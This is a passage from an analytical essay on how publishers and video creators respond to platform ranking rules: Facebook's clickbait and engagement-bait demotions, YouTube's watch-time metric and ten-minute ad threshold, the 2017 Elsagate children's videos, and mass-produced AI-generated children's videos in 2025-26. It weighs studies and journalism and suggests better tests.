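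BuzzSumo also reported more "tribal and partisan" sharing, and the paper argues that headlines appealing to readers' political emotions had become a prominent form of clickbait, though it acknowledges that no published academic research had established this. If the paper is right, publishers had moved from one trick to another that the rule didn't cover. But one of the BuzzSumo reports it relies on covers March to May 2017, and Facebook announced its post-level rule on 17 May, so most of the headlines in that report can't have been a response to the rule.

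We also can't assume that the replacement was more harmful. In the paper's experiments, participants read the same economic news under a randomly assigned headline, either neutral or partisan and emotional. The emotional headlines had no detectable effect on hostility between parties, trust in online news or how much readers remembered.

Facebook introduced the rule at different times in different languages, which would allow a better test. It added Dutch, Hungarian, Turkish and five other languages in July 2018, but Indonesian and Bengali only in December. A researcher could classify the headlines that publishers wrote in each language over those months. If Dutch publishers gave up clickbait in the summer and Indonesian ones in the winter, a general change in fashion would be unlikely to explain it. The researcher would have to count every headline published, including those that hardly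 anyone saw, because a sample of popular posts would again reflect the ranker's choices.

### Engagement bait and "meaningful interactions"

A metric that rewards likes, shares and comments gives publishers a reason to ask for them. Facebook calls posts that do this "engagement bait", and in December 2017 it began to demote them. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, estimated the effect on 136 news sites from August 2017 to March 2018. They compared visits from Facebook with visits to the same sites from Twitter, which hadn't changed its ranking. This removes the effect of major stories and other changes in the news that affect both networks equally.

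Visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to visits from Twitter. The fall was concentrated among the most recently founded quarter of the sites, which Chiou and Tucker had expected to rely more on engagement bait. Sites that were good at attracting visitors from search engines seemed to recover in January, but the others did not. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the first group had replaced engagement bait with something equally effective or had found another way to game the ranking.

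This would be a remarkably fast response, but the evidence for it is thin. The 14% estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. As a check, Chiou and Tucker compared October with November, before the rule existed. They found no statistically significant change, but their estimate corresponds to a fall of about 20%, larger than the effect they attribute to the rule. The rule began on 18 December, so more than half of that month came before it, and a dip in December followed by a recovery in January is hard to interpret. They also measured visits rather than posts, so they couldn't observe whether any site had changed what it wrote.

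At the end of January 2018, Facebook made a larger change, which it said would promote "meaningful" interactions between people. The new ranking favoured posts from friends and family over public posts by publishers and businesses. It also gave more weight to interactions such as comments and reshares, and a post can provoke many comments by making people angry.

Citing internal Facebook documents, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, had complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive content and that his staff felt pressure to produce it. The Journal also reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the change in ranking.

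The Polish estimate concerns what the party published, so a reordering of old posts can't explain it. It also includes the party's own explanation for the change, which traffic figures don't provide. But it is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that has become more negative may find it convenient to blame Facebook. Researchers could check the estimate by classifying all of the party's posts from before and after January 2018, along with its speeches or leaflets, which no ranker selects. If the speeches or leaflets had become equally negative, the cause would more likely be Polish politics.

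Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect of the 2018 change on visits to news sites, although publishers had feared large losses. They estimated a fall of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. They had data for only the first two months. Even a precise estimate of zero would not rule out a large response by publishers. If Facebook had demoted news and publishers had made up for it with more provocative posts, visits could have stayed the same while the content got worse.

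Researchers who study later changes face the same difficulty. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) estimates how visible news outlets' posts were from the reactions they received, after checking reactions against views. Reactions would also fall if outlets began writing duller posts, so a decline on the date of a known change to the algorithm is better evidence of the ranker's effect than a gradual decline.

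### Longer videos and the ten-minute threshold

YouTube made it easy for creators to respond to watch time. A week after announcing the new ranking, it gave its partners a report on the watch time of their videos and channels (YouTube, *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download*, 2012). Creators responded to the metric in opposite ways that year, so at least one group had misunderstood it. Some lengthened their videos, while others shortened theirs because they believed that YouTube rewarded the percentage of a video that people watched.

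Long videos have since become much more common. American creators uploaded 6.6 million videos of at least 20 minutes in the first quarter of 2026, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to Tubular Labs data cited in EMARKETER's *Long-form YouTube is becoming a serious TV-equivalent media buy* (2026). The ranker can't have produced this increase by reordering old videos, because these are new uploads. But the increase came more than a decade after the switch to watch time, and creators may have had other reasons to make long videos, including sponsorship and advertising. They may also have uploaded more videos of every length.

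Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, isolated one of these reasons. YouTube used to allow more ad breaks in videos of ten minutes or longer, which creators called the "ten-minute trick". In November 2015 it launched a new tool for ad breaks. Kerkhof used the threshold and the launch to estimate how creators change their content when they can show more advertising. Her data covered more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million videos.

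The opportunity to show more advertising led creators to cut mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and turn to niche subjects. Kerkhof explains this shift by competition. Viewers dislike advertising, and if a creator adds breaks to a video on a popular subject, they can easily switch to a competitor with fewer. A creator with an unusual subject has fewer competitors, so they can show more advertising without losing as many viewers.

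Kerkhof's result is stronger evidence about creators' behavior than the changes in Facebook traffic, because it is about what creators made rather than how many people saw it. The advertising rule also changed what a video could earn without changing the ranker's metric, so the study comes close to comparing creators' behavior under a fixed ranker. The ranker may have changed for other reasons during those years, but that would bias the result only if the changes affected creators differently depending on how much advertising they could add.

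When YouTube made longer videos more profitable, creators moved away from what was already popular, whereas the reply girls had attached their videos to whatever was popular that day. A financial incentive can therefore change what creators make without filling the site with copies or clickbait, so a shift in content after a new rule is not in itself evidence of gaming.

Video lengths could also help to separate the effects of the advertising rule from those of the ranking metric. PremiumBeat, a blog for video makers, observed that many YouTube videos ended just after the ten-minute mark, and reported that YouTube had lowered the rule's threshold to eight minutes. Watch time gives creators no special reason to make a video just over ten minutes long rather than nine and a half. If the cluster just above ten minutes moved to just above eight after the change, it would be hard to explain the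 move by viewers' tastes or by anything the ranker did.

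## The Elsagate videos of 2017

Creators who stretched their videos past ten minutes were responding to a rule YouTube had published. The incentives behind the Elsagate videos are harder to establish, because most of their makers stayed anonymous and outsiders never saw how the ranker scored the videos. The evidence comes from journalists, an artist's essay, YouTube's announcements and one large academic study, which collected at least part of its data a year after YouTube began removing the videos in bulk.

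### What the videos were and how children found them

The name Elsagate covers several kinds of video. Some imitated cartoons such as *Peppa Pig* and *PAW Patrol* but showed the characters coming to harm. In others, adults dressed as superheroes and princesses acted out crude or frightening scenes, usually without dialogue, so speakers of any language could follow them. Some parents filmed their own children in situations that many viewers found distressing. The name also covers a much larger number of nursery rhymes, toy videos and colour lessons that were merely strange.

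Such channels existed by 2014. Webs and Tiaras, a Canadian channel of scenes acted in costume, started in March 2016. The Guardian wrote about it and three nearly identical channels that June. In March 2017 the BBC reported on hundreds of imitation cartoons. The name Elsagate spread over the summer, as volunteers on Reddit collected examples. The New York Times covered the videos on 4 November. Two days later the artist James Bridle published *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), which described them as a product of YouTube's whole system.

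Children found the videos through search, recommendations and autoplay. A search for a favourite programme could bring up an imitation, and autoplay could follow it with another. Children also found them on YouTube Kids, an app YouTube launched in 2015 and filled with videos that software selected from the main site. The app had more than 11 million viewers a week. According to the New York Times, as quoted in NextDraft's *The Bytes Watch*, disturbing videos got past the app's filters "either by mistake or because bad actors have found ways to fool" them.

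GBH's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids?* (2017) pointed out that both the makers and Google earned money from advertisements beside or during the videos. The Register's *Better filters won't cure this* (2017) quotes an explanation that children's animation suited cheap producers because they could reuse existing character models and recorded movements, and because standards were lower than for other animation. They could therefore make money by producing many videos, even if each one earned little.

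### Signs of gaming

The titles are the clearest sign that suppliers were trying to influence the ranking. One video Bridle discusses has a title that begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors Finger Family". The Finger Family is a nursery rhyme, and the wrong heads are cartoon heads that land on the wrong bodies. Hardly anyone would search for the whole title, but a parent or child might well search for part of it. The A.V. Club's *Take a trip to the automated hellscape of YouTube videos* adds that such words could also get a video recommended alongside legitimate children's programmes.

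Harmless channels used the same method. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group of professional children's entertainers, released about one video a week, with titles that combined the Finger Family with Halloween, farm animals or Batman. A keyword-stuffed title is therefore evidence that a creator was responding to the ranking, but not that the video would upset a child. Creators in the clickbait game also combine tricks with real effort.

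By borrowing characters, the videos gained both search traffic and trust. Parents trust Peppa Pig because the company behind her checks every episode. In a list of search results, an imitation looks much like the original, so the imitator benefits from that trust without doing the checking. When Bridle searched for the episode where Peppa visits the dentist, a frightening imitation appeared on the first page of results.

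The number of videos also suggests gaming. Bridle put the number of Finger Family videos at 17 million or more. In *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters*, the New York Times connected a channel called Super Ares TV with Super Hermes TV, Super Apollo TV and Super Hera TV through their similar names, lettering and animation. Super Zeus TV had links to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, and a man who worked for the site said that a team of about 100 people was making the videos. Reporters in Quebec found identical videos on many channels apparently run by the same people. A team of that size is hard to explain except as a business, which needed YouTube to show its videos to people.

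Advertising may not have been everyone's motive. One of the people behind Webs and Tiaras described it as a project among friends and denied using bots to raise its view count. For a channel that earned a share of advertising revenue, imitating popular cartoons would be an example of the cobra effect. Other channels may have blindly copied whatever was doing well.

In June 2017, YouTube announced that it would remove advertisements from videos showing family characters in violent or offensive situations. This reduced what the videos could earn without changing how the ranker scored them, so it resembles a fixed-ranker comparison and could help test the advertising motive. If advertising was the main motive, uploads should have fallen over the following months, but there seems to be no published count of them. People were still finding disturbing videos in November, though those could have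 been old uploads, or YouTube may have been slow to enforce the rule.

YouTube began ranking by watch time in 2012 and *Frozen* came out in 2013, so upload dates can't show that any Elsa video was made for reasons unrelated to watch time.

### The ranker's part

Bridle found the Wrong Heads video by searching for "finger family" in a private browser window, where earlier searches shouldn't affect the results. It ranked high even though its channel had only 170 subscribers and very few views, so popularity alone doesn't explain its rank. The search system presumably also relied on the words in the title, which made it worthwhile to stuff titles with keywords.

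Watch time was also a poor metric for toddlers. YouTube says in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019) that its main site "has never been for kids under 13". Adults can leave a video they dislike, so their watch time partly reflects what they like. A two-year-old may keep watching because she is frightened or doesn't know how to stop the video. Her behaviour therefore gives YouTube little basis for screening out harmful videos the way the platform does in the clickbait game.

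This is close to the change of regime that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Watch time means something different when viewers can't judge a video, and a ranker can overlook that difference even if no creator is gaming it. Autoplay made the problem worse by adding watch time that nobody had chosen.

Some of the videos were suitable for their intended audience. Many of the violent Peppa Pig videos were obvious parodies, according to Bridle, and children also came across *PONY.MOV*, an adult parody of *My Little Pony*. A video on how to sharpen knives is an even clearer case. The security company Sophos lists it among the unsuitable videos that the BBC programme Newsround found in a later check of YouTube Kids. Such a lesson can be excellent, and its maker needn't have done anything to attract children, but YouTube's software showed it to the wrong audience.

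Bridle also suspected that nobody had planned some of the videos. Online shops had once offered T-shirts with violent slogans because someone had combined an unchecked list of verbs with an image generator. Video makers might similarly use software to combine stock animation, soundtracks and keywords. The title of the Wrong Heads video, which Bridle took as proof of automation, is weak evidence for it, since the human performers of Bounce Patrol used similar titles.

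The ranker isn't necessarily to blame for a video that its makers didn't intend. YouTube's ranker made no videos, and any software that generated them belonged to the makers. If that software used keywords because they ranked well, its output was part of the makers' response to the ranking.

### A study of 233,337 videos

The most detailed figures come from Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*. They took 64 search phrases from the titles of videos posted on Reddit's Elsagate forum and collected the first 30 results for each. They added the videos of 33 channels that forum users had accused of publishing disturbing content. From these 1,074 videos, they followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps, which gave them 233,337 "Elsagate-related" videos.

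That label is misleading, since more than 99% of these videos were included only because YouTube recommended them somewhere near a suspected one. The researchers built three other sets the same way, starting from ordinary children's cartoons, random videos, and videos popular in five countries in November 2018.

They then labelled 4,797 videos from all four sets by hand. Two of the researchers and one of 76 students judged each video, and the majority label was kept. A video counted as disturbing if it was aimed at children aged one to five but deserved anything stricter than the mildest American film rating. Such content included sexual hints and child abuse, but also injections and scary sound effects. A video counted as restricted if it was unsuitable for anyone under 17 and not aimed at toddlers. The labellers' agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the boundaries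 between categories were not obvious.

Of the 2,380 Elsagate-related videos with labels, 857 were disturbing and 324 were restricted. These shares are high because the researchers deliberately included the suspected starting videos in the sample.

Papadamou and colleagues trained a classifier to label the rest from each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics. It chose the right label out of four only 64% of the time, so they merged "disturbing" and "restricted" into "inappropriate" and the other two labels into "appropriate", which raised accuracy to 84.3%. The classifier labeled 2,447 of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos inappropriate, or about 1.05%. The share was 0.45% in the set that started from ordinary cartoons and 0.72% in the set that started from random videos.

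The labellers had marked 1,181 of the Elsagate-related videos as disturbing or restricted. If the classifier agreed with all those judgements, it found only about 1,270 more among the remaining 231,000, or 0.5%. By this measure, videos that YouTube recommended near Elsagate videos were hardly more likely to be inappropriate than those it recommended near ordinary cartoons.

### Following the recommendations

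Papadamou and colleagues also simulated a toddler tapping at the screen. Their program searched for a phrase, chose one of the top ten results at random, then chose one of that video's recommendations, and continued for ten steps. It repeated this 100 times for each phrase. The random walks reached at least one video that the classifier judged inappropriate 3.5% of the time for Elsagate phrases without their inappropriate words, and 1.3% of the time for phrases about ordinary cartoons.

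The true figures are probably much higher. The researchers inspected all 338 videos that the classifier flagged during the walks and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 videos it passed, and 1.6% of those were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it caught. This estimate is based on only about five disturbing videos, so the true number could be a third as large. Even then, the classifier would have missed most of the disturbing videos. The 1.1% estimate for the larger set may also be too low because of similar misses.

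The walks don't support the idea that recommendations steadily led children towards worse videos. That should have made each step riskier than the one before, but Papadamou and colleagues found most of the inappropriate videos early in the walks, and fewer at each later step. For Peppa Pig phrases, 2.3% of walks had reached an inappropriate video at the first step and 2.9% after all ten. For Elsa and Spiderman phrases, the figure rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, so recommendations mattered more there.

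In the Elsagate-related set, 0.6% of the recommendations from appropriate videos led to an inappropriate one, compared with 3.3% of those from inappropriate videos. A child tapping a recommendation at random was therefore about five times as likely to reach an inappropriate video if already watching one, though about 97% of the recommendations from inappropriate videos still led to appropriate ones.

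Inappropriate videos made up 1.05% of the set but received 0.7% of its recommendations. If the ranker had favoured them, they should have received more than 1.05%. This comparison is rough, because the set includes the suspected starting videos whether or not YouTube ever recommended them.

None of this directly measures what children saw. The simulated toddler chose at random from ten recommendations, while autoplay chooses for the viewer, and real children are drawn to some thumbnails more than others. The study excluded YouTube Kids because YouTube gives researchers no way to collect videos from the app. Two years later, the doctoral thesis *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (Papadamou, 2021) described the recommender's role in promoting problematic content as still "not entirely understood".

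### Whether the most-watched videos were disturbing

Papadamou and colleagues found that, among the labelled Elsagate-related videos, suitable ones had substantially more views than disturbing ones. Time online doesn't explain the difference, because across all the labelled videos the disturbing ones had been online longer, for an average of 942 days compared with 866 for the suitable ones. This is evidence against the ranker's tail itself being disturbing, since disturbing videos should then have been among the most watched.

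Earlier removals are a more serious problem for this finding. By late November 2017, YouTube said it had removed more than 150,000 videos, and the researchers could collect only what was left. Popular videos attract more complaints, so YouTube may have removed the most successful disturbing videos first. It closed Toy Freaks, for example, a channel on which a father filmed his daughters in upsetting situations. The channel had over 8 million subscribers and was the 68th most popular on YouTube when Bridle wrote about it. The authorities later said the father would not face criminal charges.

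Bots may also have inflated the view counts, though it isn't clear which kind of video they mainly watched. Bridle believed that bots accounted for many of the views of Finger Family videos, which were often harmless. The real gap in views between suitable and disturbing videos is smaller than it looks if bots mainly watched the suitable ones, and larger if they mainly watched the disturbing ones.

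Disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes than suitable ones, which led Papadamou and colleagues to suspect another kind of manipulation. Restricted videos, which weren't aimed at children, also had a higher proportion of likes than suitable ones, so the likes may have come from adults who sought out crude parodies and enjoyed them.

Bridle's figures from before the large removals also show harmless videos near the top. Little Baby Bum, a nursery rhyme channel, was the seventh most popular on YouTube, with 13 billion views from 515 videos. In the talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, Bridle mentions a video with 30 million views in which someone opens toy eggs. So the most-watched children's videos in 2017 seem to have been mostly songs and toys, with some from a few disturbing channels.

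However, total views do not determine the results when a child searches for Peppa Pig. A video with few views can still be in the tail for a given search, as the Wrong Heads video was. The finding about views is therefore evidence against the claim that disturbing videos were YouTube's biggest successes with children, but such videos could still have come top for particular searches.

### YouTube's account and Bridle's

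YouTube's announcements focused on the people supplying the videos. On 22 November 2017, Johanna Wright, the company's vice president of product management, described in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* a growing trend of content that "attempts to pass as family-friendly, but is clearly not". In December, the chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, wrote in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* that "some bad actors are exploiting our openness".

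This description fits the imitation cartoons well. Papadamou and colleagues report that disturbing videos usually had innocent thumbnails and often used the same tags as suitable ones. Of the labelled Elsagate-related videos with "Peppa" in the title, 78.6% were disturbing. The sample started from suspected videos, so this figure is not an estimate for all Peppa Pig videos. The stricter rules in Wright's account also covered videos that might endanger a child "even if that was not the uploader's intent".

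But neither announcement discussed how YouTube's recommendations had helped these videos find an audience. Malik Ducard, YouTube's head of family and learning content, had told the New York Times that the inappropriate videos were "the extreme needle in the haystack". Even if the videos were rare, YouTube's systems could still have made them easier to find.

Bridle accepted that there were bad actors and that some of the videos were trolling, but argued that this explained too little. A prankster might make a violent parody, and a popular channel might invent a game about crying babies. Other channels would copy both, combine them with nursery rhymes and put the result in front of children. By then it would be impossible to tell who had intended what, or which parts were made by people and which by automation. Bridle concluded that "the system is complicit in the abuse" (quoted in The Register),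 because YouTube's advertising model paid for this process and its ranking spread the results.

In *The Great Distractor* (2021), Bridle went further and argued that creators were meeting a demand that came from the recommendation algorithm, not from viewers. On this view, the algorithm was like a traffic system that detects drivers slowing down to look at a crash and causes more crashes. The analogy shows how a ranker can misinterpret attention. But many children were fascinated by toy eggs and nursery rhymes, so not all of the demand came from the algorithm, and Papadamou and colleagues' data give no sign that the algorithm favoured inappropriate videos.

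Bridle is probably right that nobody can tell the human contribution from the automated one by watching the videos. But an analyst can still count uploads to measure how suppliers respond to a change in rewards, whether people or programs made the videos.

### What YouTube did, and with what effect

YouTube's figures on its response in 2017 come from Wright and Wojcicki and from a statement the company gave to BuzzFeed News on 27 November. KTVU's *YouTube updates policy to ban unaccompanied kids from live-streaming* quotes YouTube's count of removals in early 2019, and YouTube described how it had limited recommendations that June.

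| Date | Measure | Scale reported by YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| From June 2017 | Removed advertisements from videos showing family characters in violent or offensive situations | 3 million videos by 22 November, then another 500,000 |
| November 2017 | Closed accounts and removed videos | More than 270 accounts and 150,000 videos |
| November 2017 | Turned off comments on videos that child predators had targeted | More than 625,000 videos |
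| December 2017 | Planned to employ more people to deal with content that might break its rules | More than 10,000 people across Google in 2018 |
| January to March 2019 | Removed videos under its child safety rules | More than 800,000 videos |
| By June 2019 | Limited recommendations of videos showing minors in risky situations | Tens of millions of videos |

Most of these measures covered more than Elsagate, so the numbers don't show how many such videos there were. In November 2017, YouTube also began to restrict videos to adults if they combined family characters with mature themes. A 2019 rule addressed deceptive labelling more directly. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, YouTube said it would remove videos with mature or violent themes if their titles, descriptions or tags explicitly targeted children.

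The figures measure how much YouTube did, but not the effect, because YouTube didn't publish how many disturbing videos children saw before and after it acted.

When Papadamou and colleagues checked their labelled videos in May 2019, 20.5% of the disturbing ones were gone, and YouTube had restricted 6.9% of the rest to adults. They concluded that YouTube's measures were not dealing with the problem in time. However, 9.65% of the suitable videos were also gone. Uploaders had deleted some videos themselves, so YouTube may not have removed all of the 20.5%. The study also couldn't include anything YouTube had removed before the researchers collected their data. It therefore shows that YouTube was slow to find the remaining videos, but not how well the removals of November 2017 worked.

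The same data could help test the effect of removing advertisements. The disturbing videos were uploaded around October 2016 on average, well before YouTube announced that rule. Papadamou and colleagues have released their labelled data, so someone could plot the uploads by month and look for a drop after June 2017. The missing videos would complicate this, but a drop among disturbing videos and not suitable ones would suggest that advertising revenue had mattered.

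The best sign of progress is that most of the 800,000 videos YouTube removed for child safety violations in early 2019 had fewer than ten views, so the recommender had barely had a chance to spread them. But this figure leaves out the videos YouTube missed, and it includes every kind of child safety violation, not only Elsagate videos.

In 2021, Wired found dozens of grotesque animated videos aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*, on YouTube pages that collected videos by topic. The videos weren't on YouTube Kids, and Wired didn't consider them a direct repeat of Elsagate. These findings suggest that YouTube had made the most obvious methods harder and that some suppliers had moved to a less closely moderated part of the site. The same year, Bridle called YouTube's measures "woefully insufficient". Bridle also thought that limits on the revenue from children's content had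 driven away many legitimate producers, though the essay gives no figures.

In June 2019, the New York Times reported that YouTube's recommendations were also bringing ordinary family videos large audiences that their uploaders had not sought. MIT Technology Review's *YouTube's algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* (2019) describes a woman in Brazil whose home video of her daughter and a friend had 400,000 views within days, largely because of automated recommendations. YouTube limited recommendations of some of these videos but declined to stop recommending videos of children altogether, because it worried about the effect on family channels.

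### A verdict on each part

The imitation cartoons came mainly from creators gaming the ranking. Teams made them in bulk, with borrowed characters and titles that make little sense except as a way to get the videos shown. Most of them would probably not have existed without a ranking that rewarded this. The search system was also partly at fault for showing them to children, because it gave so much weight to words that any uploader could type.

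The strange recombinations were also part of the suppliers' response, though many of their makers may have been copying without understanding.

YouTube was responsible for using watch time and autoplay with viewers who couldn't judge what they were watching or choose to stop. This would have been a mistake even if no creator had exploited it. But if all the videos had been harmless, the main problem would probably have been the hours spent watching videos of toy eggs and nursery rhymes.

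Showing children an adult parody on the main site was the ranker's own error if the uploader had clearly labelled it for adults, but it was the result of gaming if the uploader had disguised it as a children's cartoon. The knife-sharpening lesson on YouTube Kids looks like a pure error by the app's filter. Outsiders had no access to the app's data, so it is unknown how many of its other failures were errors and how many were deceptions by uploaders.

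The claim that the recommender led children step by step towards disturbing videos remains unproven, and the random walks are mostly evidence against it. The failure with the family videos of 2019, by contrast, was entirely the ranker's, because nobody had gamed the ranking.

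## AI-generated children's videos on YouTube

In 2017, one of the businesses behind the imitation cartoons needed a team of about 100 people. With generative AI, one person can now make children's videos faster than that team could. Critics call the mass-produced, poor-quality ones "AI slop". Because production is cheap, suppliers no longer have to guess which videos will score well before making them, which gives them a new way to respond to a ranking.

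### Making more videos until one does well

Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes a lesson by Monique Hinton, who has more than a million followers on YouTube. She asked ChatGPT for simple, repetitive song lyrics with nonsense words and put them into a video generator. Minutes later she had a colourful reel of smiling children and dancing animals. In the Brookings Institution webinar *Behind the Screen* (2026), Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies what toddlers watch on YouTube, summed up the advice in such tutorials as "Just make them at scale and something will trend".

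The advice can make economic sense. A video is worth making if

p × R > c

where p is the probability that it becomes a hit, R is the income from a hit and c is the cost of making it. Suppose that one video in a thousand earns $200 and the others earn nothing, so the average video brings in 20 cents. At $50 a video, the supplier loses nearly everything. At 5 cents, 10,000 videos cost $500 and bring in about $2,000. The supplier doesn't need to know why the hits did well, because the ranker tries the videos on viewers and the view counts identify the winners.

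A supplier that makes more videos also gets more extreme ones. If the videos' scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9. The difference is greater with heavier tails. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law model with β = 5, the largest error among 10,000 videos is typically almost four times the largest among 50.

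A ranker can show only what is in the pool, but suppliers who publish thousands of random variations will make some strange videos by accident, and the ranker will find those that score well. The supplier is then helping the ranker search the tail. A supplier who makes variations on the high-scoring videos continues the search from there, much as El and Zou's language models learned from the posts their audience preferred.

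### The channel with 10,000 videos

*AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the children's channel Jo Jo Funland, which started in August 2025, posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, an average of about 50 a day. Sesame Street has published about 3,900 in 20 years on YouTube. An earlier count by Carla Engelbrecht, who has worked on digital products for Sesame Street and PBS Kids, supports the figure for Jo Jo Funland. She wrote in *5 kinds of kids slop* that the channel had posted 7,770 videos by 20 January 2026, or roughly one every half hour.

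Those videos had 3.1 million views between them, only about 400 each. But one song about riding in a car had almost 50,000 views when Sullivan wrote about it, some 125 times the January average. This is what one would expect if a few successes make up for many failures, but it doesn't establish that the channel learned from its successes. To test that, someone could sort its uploads by date and subject and check whether a subject became more common after a video about it did well.

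In the car song, children ride without seat belts and sing "Red means stop, and green means right". Another channel's song about the American states shows the name "Conmecticut". Such mistakes probably don't attract views. More likely, they remain because checking costs money and a ranker that measures clicks or watch time doesn't reward it. Other oddities may help a video's score. Radesky describes exploding ice cream, surprise eggs and a pregnant vulture as holding a small child's attention, and says that creators add trending subjects such as the Olympics, hoping to reach more feeds.

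Some makers of AI videos don't work by trial and error on this scale. One man told NPR that he spent one or two hours on each video and earned $9,000 in his best month (republished by MPR News, 2025). Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes animated AI songs full-time, told The New York Times that she modeled her work on existing children's television. AI visuals alone are therefore poor evidence of bad faith or automated search.

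### What The New York Times measured

In February 2026, The New York Times published an investigation by Arijeta Lajka, *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*. Over several weeks, the newspaper played videos from popular children's channels such as *CoComelon*, *Bluey* and *Ms. Rachel* in a private browser at different times of day. After each video, it spent 15 minutes scrolling through the Shorts that YouTube recommended. It reviewed more than 1,000 videos, checking for YouTube's AI label and visual errors and using an AI detector.

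In one 15-minute session, which began with CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. A speaker at the Brookings Institution webinar later repeated this figure as if it described what YouTube generally recommends after popular preschool shows, but it comes from that session alone, and the article gives no average for the others. The session also used a private browser with no viewing history, so it shows what YouTube recommends to a viewer it has very little data on. The figure could be higher or lower for a child who has used the same account for a year.

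Even an exact average would leave open why the feed contained so many AI videos. Let p be the share of AI videos among the Shorts available for such a viewer, and let b be the number of times as likely the ranker is to show an AI video as any other. The AI share of the feed is then

b × p / (b × p + 1 − p)

Several combinations give a feed that is 40% AI.

| AI share of the available Shorts (p) | How many times as likely the ranker is to show an AI video (b) |
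|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 80% | 1/6 |

In the first row the ranker strongly favours AI videos, and in the last it holds most of them back. The investigation covered only the feed, so its data can't distinguish between these cases. Estimating p would require a random sample of the available Shorts, including those hardly anyone sees. Even a high b wouldn't prove that the ranker had erred without being gamed, because suppliers might have selected videos that score well. A fixed-pool comparison, in which YouTube ran another ranker on the same Shorts, would show how much of the AI share depends on the ranking.

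There are reasons to think p was high. Most AI video tools produce short clips by default, and none of those the newspaper described lasted longer than about 30 seconds. A child who watches 30-second clips to the end sees 30 of them in 15 minutes, while a traditional animation studio may release only a few videos a month. Lajka said on a podcast quoted by the news site Futurism that she had expected more *Bluey* Shorts after watching *Bluey*, but there may not have been enough of them to fill the session.

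The most widely cited numbers on the supply of AI videos come from Kapwing, a company that sells AI video tools. According to Search Engine Journal, Kapwing found that one in five Shorts recommended to new users was AI slop, and that 278 of 15,000 trending channels, or about 2%, made only slop. Comparing these two percentages can't show how much the ranker favors slop, because one channel can upload thousands of videos and a list of trending channels includes only those that have already succeeded. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that Kapwing later tested a new TikTok account and put the share of slop there at 59%. The difference between the two sites could come from the supply, the ranker or both.

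AI-generated music can be uploaded in large volumes and still reach few listeners. The streaming service Tidal said that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days in late 2026 were entirely AI-generated, according to Music Feeds' *YouTube Cracks Down On AI-Generated Music In Major Win For Human Artists*. Of the tracks it had identified as AI-generated, 96% had not been played in three months. Without the same figure for music by unknown human artists, we can't tell whether listeners and the ranker avoided AI music or whether most new tracks go unheard. But a supplier whose tracks cost almost nothing to make may still profit if only a few of them become popular.

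### YouTube's response

YouTube already barred repetitive videos from earning money, and in 2025 it began to call them "inauthentic content". Boing Boing's *YouTube cracks down on AI slop* (2026) quotes a January 2026 letter in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on the systems the company uses against spam and clickbait.

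That month, Kapwing reported that 16 of the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers had disappeared or lost their videos. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, writes that YouTube terminated all 16, which had 4.7 billion views between them. But according to ARY News' *YouTube deletes viral 'AI slop' channels with millions of subscribers*, YouTube confirmed only 11 removals, for breaking its rules on spam, scams and deceptive practices. A Verge report reproduced by techyes adds that YouTube suspended one more from its partner programme, and that the owners of the rest had renamed, hidden or deleted them. The channels built up the 4.7 billion views before they disappeared, so the total doesn't measure how much less slop viewers saw afterwards.

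YouTube took further action when journalists sent it examples. It cut off advertising revenue for all five channels that The New York Times had named and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It removed a video in which animals change colour after someone injects them, but Lajka found similar ones on the same channel. It terminated seven channels after Sullivan's article. These cases show that YouTube was willing to enforce its rules, but that its own systems had missed channels a reporter could find.

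In April, the campaign group Fairplay sent YouTube a letter signed by more than 200 organisations and experts, including the American Federation of Teachers. The letter asked YouTube to stop recommending AI-generated videos to people under 18, according to Abdullahi in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*. This would change the ranker but not the pool of videos on YouTube.

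YouTube introduced automatic labels the following month. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* notes that the prominent label applies to photorealistic videos but not to animated ones, which gives creators a reason to choose animation. Most of the AI videos that reach children seem to be cartoons. BusinessDay reported that, according to YouTube, the labels don't affect recommendations or eligibility for advertising revenue.

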